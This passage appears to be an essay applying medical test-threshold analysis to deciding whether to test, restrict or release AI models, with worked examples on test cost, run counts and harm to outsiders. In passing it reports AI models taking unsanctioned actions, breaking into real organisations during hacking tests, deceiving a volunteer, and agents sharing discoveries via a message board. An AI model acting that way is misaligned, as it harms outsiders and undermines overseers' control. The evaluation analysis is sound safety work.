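Suppose *L* is 1,000 and *C* is 50, in arbitrary units, so a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a needless restriction. The test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, as in earlier examples.

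| Cost and harm of the test (*r*) | Release below | Restrict without testing above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 29% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 19% |
| 35 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| about 40 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

As the test gets more costly, the range in which it is worth running shrinks from both ends and disappears when *r* is a little over 40. Beyond that point, the developer should never run the test, however uncertain they are.

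In the earlier screening example, a system that tested positive had a 27% probability of being dangerous. The developer should run a second test if *r* is 5, but restrict the system immediately if *r* is 20. The expected loss is 36.5 for restriction, 33.8 for testing with the cheaper test, 48.8 for testing with the more expensive one, and 270 for release. Near the upper limit, a developer loses little by choosing wrongly between testing and restricting, but loses a great deal by releasing the system.

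Restriction can be temporary. If the only available test has an expected harm of 20, the developer can restrict the model now and test it once someone finds a safer way.

When *r* is 5, even the 2% base rate falls inside the range, so without a screening test the developer should give every system the deeper test. A negative screening result lowers the probability to 0.2%, which is below the range, so the 93% of systems that screen negative don't need the deeper test.

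A quicker check, which doesn't require knowing the test's accuracy, is that even a perfect test can save no more than the expected loss of the best option without it. At 27%, that loss is 36.5. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a paper on business uses of AI, applies the same check to money. In one example, a live trial would cost $200,000 but perfect information would be worth only $88,629, so the paper recommends a $15,000 run in shadow mode instead.

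### What counts as confirmation?

With no more tests to come, the developer should restrict the model if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which gives an action threshold of

*C* / (*L* + *C*)

In the example this is 50/1,050, or 4.8%. No scientist would call a danger confirmed at 4.8%, and the developer shouldn't announce it as confirmed. But 4.8% is enough to act on, so a precautionary designation is reasonable if the developer says plainly that it has acted on a possibility.

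A developer that waits to act until danger is more likely than not has an action threshold of 50%. It therefore treats a missed danger as no worse than a needless restriction, whether or not it means to.

Doctors seem to make a similar mistake. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of when doctors should treat suspected tuberculosis without a firm diagnosis. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and the treatment put the threshold at about a 2% to 3% probability of tuberculosis. Most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%, possibly because they consider a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than a death they failed to prevent.

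Doctors lower the threshold when a patient is very ill. In one of the five studies, researchers gave doctors in South Africa hypothetical cases of people with HIV who might also have tuberculosis. They used the doctors' choices to work out the probability of tuberculosis at which the doctors would treat, and then the range of probabilities in which a rapid laboratory test would be useful.

| Hospital patient with possible tuberculosis outside the brain | Treat above, if no test is available | Test between |
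| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | 79.6% | 8.2% and 97% |
| Unstable | 3.4% | 0.08% and 23% |

The same disease and the same test lead to very different decisions, depending on how soon a mistake could kill the patient. A safety framework with one standard of confirmation for every danger does not account for this difference in urgency.

The action threshold also determines which results could change the decision. At a probability of 27%, the developer would restrict the model anyway, so only a negative second test could change the decision. In the example, a negative result lowers the probability to 3.7%, just under the threshold. At 2%, the developer would release the model, so only a positive result could change the decision. Testers therefore need high sensitivity when the probability starts above the action threshold, because they must be able to trust a negative result, and high specificity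 when it starts below.

A test is worthless if no result would change the decision. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* describes a $140,000 trial that looked worth $335,104, but the proposed project was too risky to pass the company's risk rule whatever the trial found.

Kaur puts the requirement in terms of odds. Call the ratio of the two losses *R* (20 in the example) and the odds of danger before the test *O*. To justify release, the test result must multiply those odds by no more than

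1 / (*RO*)

At a probability of 27%, the odds are 0.37, so the result has to reduce them at least 7.3-fold. A negative result from the example test reduces them 9.5-fold, which is enough.

Testers can also use the thresholds to work out how accurate a test must be. *Application of GRADE*, a paper on writing medical guidelines, describes a panel on cow's milk allergy that did something similar. Its members first said how sure they would have to be to start treatment, and how sure to rule the allergy out and stop testing. They then used those answers to determine how accurate a test had to be. In the AI example, at 27% and with specificity fixed at 95%, a test costing 5 needs a sensitivity of at least 89%, and a test costing 20 needs about 95%.

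These accuracy figures must be for the systems that reach the second test. If the second test repeats half of the first test's false alarms, its specificity among those systems is 50%, and the range with *r* at 5 shrinks to between 3.2% and 16%. The 27% result is then above the range, so the developer should restrict the system immediately rather than run a second test that would mostly repeat the screen's result.

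### Moving the cut-off

So far we have treated the cut-off as fixed, but most AI tests produce a score, and testers can choose the cut-off for a positive result. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, points out that the best cut-off depends on the probability of disease before the test. A calculation that leaves this out gives too narrow a range of probabilities at which testing is worthwhile, so doctors test too little.

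The effect can be large. Suppose scores follow bell curves of the same width for safe and dangerous systems, and testers know both curves. At 27%, they should lower the cut-off until the test catches about 98% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags about 22% of safe ones. Testing then has an expected loss of about 32 even when *r* is 20, less than the 36.5 for restriction. With *r* at 5, testing is worthwhile from about 0.7% to about 75%.

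This reverses the earlier conclusion that a 27% result justifies immediate restriction when *r* is 20. However, nobody has measured such curves for dangerous AI capabilities, and the calculation relies on their tails, which are the hardest part to estimate. Testers could still use a stricter standard for clearing a model that has already been flagged than for one that hasn't. They need to set that standard before they see the score, or they could change it to get the answer they want.

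### When danger makes the test itself more harmful

So far we have treated *r* as the same for every system. Computing costs are roughly the same across systems, but the harm done during a test varies. In AISI's July hacking test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions far more often than the other models, so the systems that testers most want to identify may also do the most damage during the test.

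Let *h* be the extra harm that testing causes if the system is dangerous. The expected loss from testing rises by *ph*, and the limits become

lower limit: (*r* + (1 − *q*)*C*) / (*sL* + (1 − *q*)*C* − *h*)

upper limit: (*qC* − *r*) / (*qC* + (1 − *s*)*L* + *h*)

If *h* is 100 and *r* is 5, the range narrows from 0.8–29% to 0.9–17%. The upper limit moves much more than the lower one because the extra harm matters only if the system is dangerous, which is more likely at the upper end. A system with a 27% result should now be restricted without a follow-up test.

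If most of the models a developer has tested were harmless, estimating *r* from the average of its past tests would understate the damage that a dangerous model would do. The warning that prompts a confirmatory test is also a reason to expect that test to do more harm than average.

Sealing the sandbox reduces *h*, but it can also lower sensitivity, because some models fail only because they lack internet access. Under the formula, removing an extra harm of 100 justifies losing up to ten percentage points of sensitivity, since a tenth of *L* is also 100. If sealing lowers sensitivity by only five points, the range is 0.9% to 22%. That is wider than with the open test, but a 27% result still falls outside it.

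### More runs, more danger

A larger test gives a more precise answer, but each run is another chance for something to go wrong. In the review that Anthropic published in July, models broke into real organisations in six of 141,006 runs. If every run carries that risk independently, the chance of at least one break-in during 10,000 runs is

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^10,000 ≈ 35%

This quickly becomes a problem under Kaur's requirements for evidence. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, and starts with even odds that a model is unsafe. Suppose also that an unsafe model misbehaves at a given rate and an acceptable one at half that rate. The table shows how many clean runs the regulator would need before release, by Kaur's calculations. The last column adds the chance of a break-in if every run were as risky as Anthropic's.

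| Misbehaviour rate of an unsafe model | Clean runs needed | Chance of at least one break-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 915 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 98% |

Kaur's figures are for prompts to a language model, most of which put nobody outside the test at risk. But for hacking tests in an environment that doesn't fully contain them, demanding very strong evidence of safety could make harm to outsiders almost certain.

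The number of runs is therefore part of *r*. If each break-in did 100 units of damage, 10,000 runs would have an expected harm of about 43, which is more than the example test can be worth at any probability. A thousand runs would have an expected harm of about 4. At a 10% probability of danger, each percentage point of sensitivity saves one unit, so another thousand runs would be worth adding only if they raised sensitivity by more than four points.

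The 35% chance of a break-in during 10,000 runs is only a rough estimate, partly because it is based on just six bad runs. Even if those runs were independent, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 60%. They almost certainly weren't independent, because four of the six attacked the same company in the same exercise. Counting the six runs as three incidents lowers the estimate to about 19%.

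The incidents also had a common cause, since all four, including the one Anthropic found later, took place in environments that the same partner had built. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent failures by models.

A shared fault changes how the harm is distributed. Suppose one environment in ten has an opening to the internet, only runs in those environments are dangerous, and the average break-in rate is still Anthropic's. A developer that does all 10,000 runs in one environment then has only about a 10% chance of any break-in, but should expect about four if that environment is open. The average number of break-ins is unchanged, but the developer can now avoid most of the harm by checking the environment beforehand or stopping at the first break-in. Those precautions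 help much less when accidents are independent.

If agents work together, the harm from 10,000 runs could be far greater than 10,000 times the harm from one. After the OpenAI agents found one another through a message board, one agent's discovery was useful to hundreds of others.

A failure rate per run depends on what counts as a run. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), which audits how evaluations report such failures, treats the unit of an attempt as essential for estimating a hazard rate. It also records whether testers told the agents the size of their budget, because without that disclosure nobody can apply the rate to a different budget. Anthropic's break-ins happened in runs that lasted many hours, so a developer can't assume the same rate for runs that last ten minutes or a week.

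### When the numbers are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows *p*. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The losses are uncertain too. Bova and colleagues considered basing their model of dangerous-capability testing on levels of risk, but chose levels of capability because there was too little data on the harm that AI systems do after release.

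The method can still help, because estimates need only be precise enough to place a system in one of three zones. If experts' estimates range from 1% to 25% and *r* is 5, every estimate supports testing, so the experts don't need to settle their disagreement.

Sometimes the estimates fall in different zones. In an earlier example, two careful people who saw the same positive result put the probability of danger at 8% and 67%. With *r* at 5, the first should test, the second should restrict, and neither should release. Expected losses are linear in *p*, so a developer that weights the two estimates equally can use their average, 37.5%, which calls for restriction. A more cautious rule, which looks at how bad each mistake could be, also calls for restriction. If the true probability is 8%, the expected loss from restricting is about 31 higher than from testing, but if it is 67%, the expected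 loss from testing is about 56 higher than from restricting.

Guessing becomes dangerous when the developer does it after seeing the result. A company that wants to launch can bring *p* below the lower limit with a slightly more optimistic estimate, and nobody can prove the estimate wrong. Writing down *L*, *C* and the base rate beforehand makes later changes visible, although it doesn't make the estimates accurate.

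The developer also has to define the danger consistently. *The threshold model revisited* warns that the classic method counts outcomes twice when they are already part of the definition of the disease. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose there is a 27% chance that a model can help someone build a weapon, a 10% chance that someone would use it that way, and a loss of 10,000 if they did. The developer can define danger as the capability, with *p* at 27% and *L* at 1,000, or as the eventual attack, with *p* at 2.7% and *L* at 10,000. Either way, release has an expected loss of 270. But if the developer multiplies 2.7% by 1,000, it counts the 10% twice and gets an expected loss of only 27.

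Some critics object that people don't make decisions like this. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, argue that doctors also respond to anticipated regret, both over harm they cause and over harm they fail to prevent. Their model has a separate term for the harm of the test, which matters for procedures such as prostate biopsies. In the model's extreme case, a doctor who decides by intuition alone never orders a test, because a test is useful only to someone who takes probabilities into account. The model is better at explaining how doctors behave than at justifying it, but it still gives good reason to expect that staff under pressure will ignore a formula, and to agree on the thresholds before there is an alarming result.

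### When the possible loss is enormous

If the danger is a pandemic or the loss of control over an AI system, *L* may be far larger than 1,000. Suppose it is 1,000,000, with everything else unchanged and *r* at 5. Testing is then worthwhile only if the probability of danger is between 0.0008% and 0.04%. Above that range, a developer should restrict the model without testing it, because a test that misses one dangerous system in ten is not nearly sensitive enough. At a probability of 27%, a test would need a sensitivity of about 99.99% to be worth running.

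After a result as worrying as that, every large value of *L* leads to restriction, so the exact value hardly matters. For a model that has passed its screening test, the decision depends almost entirely on *L*, which is the number people know least about. At 0.2%, the developer should release the model if *L* is 1,000 and restrict it if *L* is 1,000,000.

The loss from restriction may also be enormous, for example if the model would speed up the search for new medicines. If *C* rises to 50,000 along with *L*, the range is again between 0.3% and 32%. A developer that assumes the worst about release but only a modest loss of sales from restriction has already partly decided the question in favor of restriction. A company that sells the model can just as easily make the opposite error.

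### When other people bear the harm

A single figure for expected loss doesn't show who bears the loss or whether they benefit from the test. A patient who accepts the risk of a biopsy also gets the diagnosis, but the volunteer whom Mythos 5 deceived got nothing from AISI's test.

Suppose a test costs the developer 5 and does 15 in harm to outsiders. A developer that counts only its own costs will run the test at 27%, though restriction is the better choice when the full 20 is counted. Making testers pay for the damage they do, as under strict liability, would correct this. But some people think harm to strangers who never agreed to the test should count for more than money the developer chooses to spend. If that harm counts double, *r* is 35, and testing is justified only between 4.2% and 8.5%.

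Outsiders also bear most of the loss from a dangerous release. If no more tests are available, a developer that expects to bear only a tenth of *L*, but all of *C*, won't restrict a model until the probability of danger reaches 33%. It won't start testing below 8%. At 6%, it would release the model untested, though counting all of *L*, it should test the model, or restrict it if no acceptable test exists. Counting only its own losses can therefore lead a developer to test too little when a release endangers others, and too much when the test itself does.

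Another response is to limit the harm directly, however useful the test is. A regulator could refuse any test with more than a 1% chance of a break-in across all its runs. At Anthropic's break-in rate, that would allow about 236 runs, if runs are independent. The number is small because the environment was poorly contained, so a tester who wanted more runs would have to build a safer environment.

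### When restriction only partly works

Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, extended Pauker and Kassirer's method to treatments that sometimes fail. AI safeguards can also fail, and if restriction in the AI example prevents only a share *e* of the loss, *eL* replaces *L* in both original formulas.

With *e* at one half and *r* at 5, the range rises to between 1.7% and 44%, and the action threshold nearly doubles to 9.1%. The developer acts later because weaker protection makes restriction less worthwhile. The model is no safer, and at 27% even restricting it has an expected loss of 171.5.

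The developer should therefore look for a stronger measure. Suppose it can withhold the model, which prevents the whole loss if the model is unsafe but causes a loss of 200 if the model is safe. At a 27% chance that the model is unsafe, withholding it has an expected loss of 146. Testing first, and withholding the model only if the result is positive, has an expected loss of about 39. An accurate test is most useful when the only reliable measure causes a large loss if the model is safe.

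The case for precautionary designations depends partly on the safeguards. If they work well and impose little burden, the developer can apply them without waiting for confirmation. If clever users can bypass half of them, the designation offers much less protection, and the developer still has to find out whether the danger is real.

### Fixed error limits and precautionary rules

A developer can avoid estimating *L*, *C* and the base rate by setting fixed limits on errors, such as missing no more than 10% of dangerous systems and wrongly flagging no more than 5% of safe ones. Ham and colleagues do this and minimise cost within the limits, so a tester could include the expected harm of each run in that cost.

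Fixed limits are easy to compare between companies, and a developer can't relax them by deciding that its model is probably harmless, which helps when the tester wants a particular answer. But the limits don't show whether to run the test, and they are the same for a model with a 1% chance of being dangerous as for one with a 50% chance. With the losses in the example and bell-curve scores, the cut-off that gives 10% misses and 5% false alarms is best only if the probability of danger before the test is about 2.9%.

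Precautionary rules put the burden of proof on whoever claims a model is safe, and the strictest forbid release until tests have ruled the danger out. This avoids assuming a model is safe just because nobody knows whether it is dangerous. But if current tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability, a strict rule would keep every capable model restricted indefinitely, and no confirmatory test could lift the restriction.

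European law combines precaution with proportionality, which requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply these requirements to tests of AI models. Several of them work for the European Commission but write in a personal capacity. A test is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk, and necessary if no less burdensome test would work as well. It is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

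Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are worrying or inconclusive. In one example, a simple hacking benchmark shows the model which lines of code contain the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, while success is only a weak sign of danger. If the model succeeds, a regulator could require a more realistic benchmark, and after that a larger and more expensive one. They think the precautionary principle is a strong reason to keep testing until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

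Their list of burdens covers money, time, and interference with the developer's business, its systems and its users. It leaves out harm to people who have nothing to do with the developer, such as the owners of the computers that agents attacked in 2026. If that harm isn't counted, a rule to keep testing until confident could require more of the long, realistic hacking tests that are most likely to hurt someone, even though precaution about the tests themselves would call for fewer.

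Counting harm to outsiders as a burden would remove much of the conflict. A regulator would still have to decide how much confidence is enough, which means weighing a missed danger against a needless restriction. Pauker and Kassirer's method expresses that comparison as the ratio of *L* to *C*, which the regulator could publish so that developers and critics can dispute it before anyone has a result to defend.
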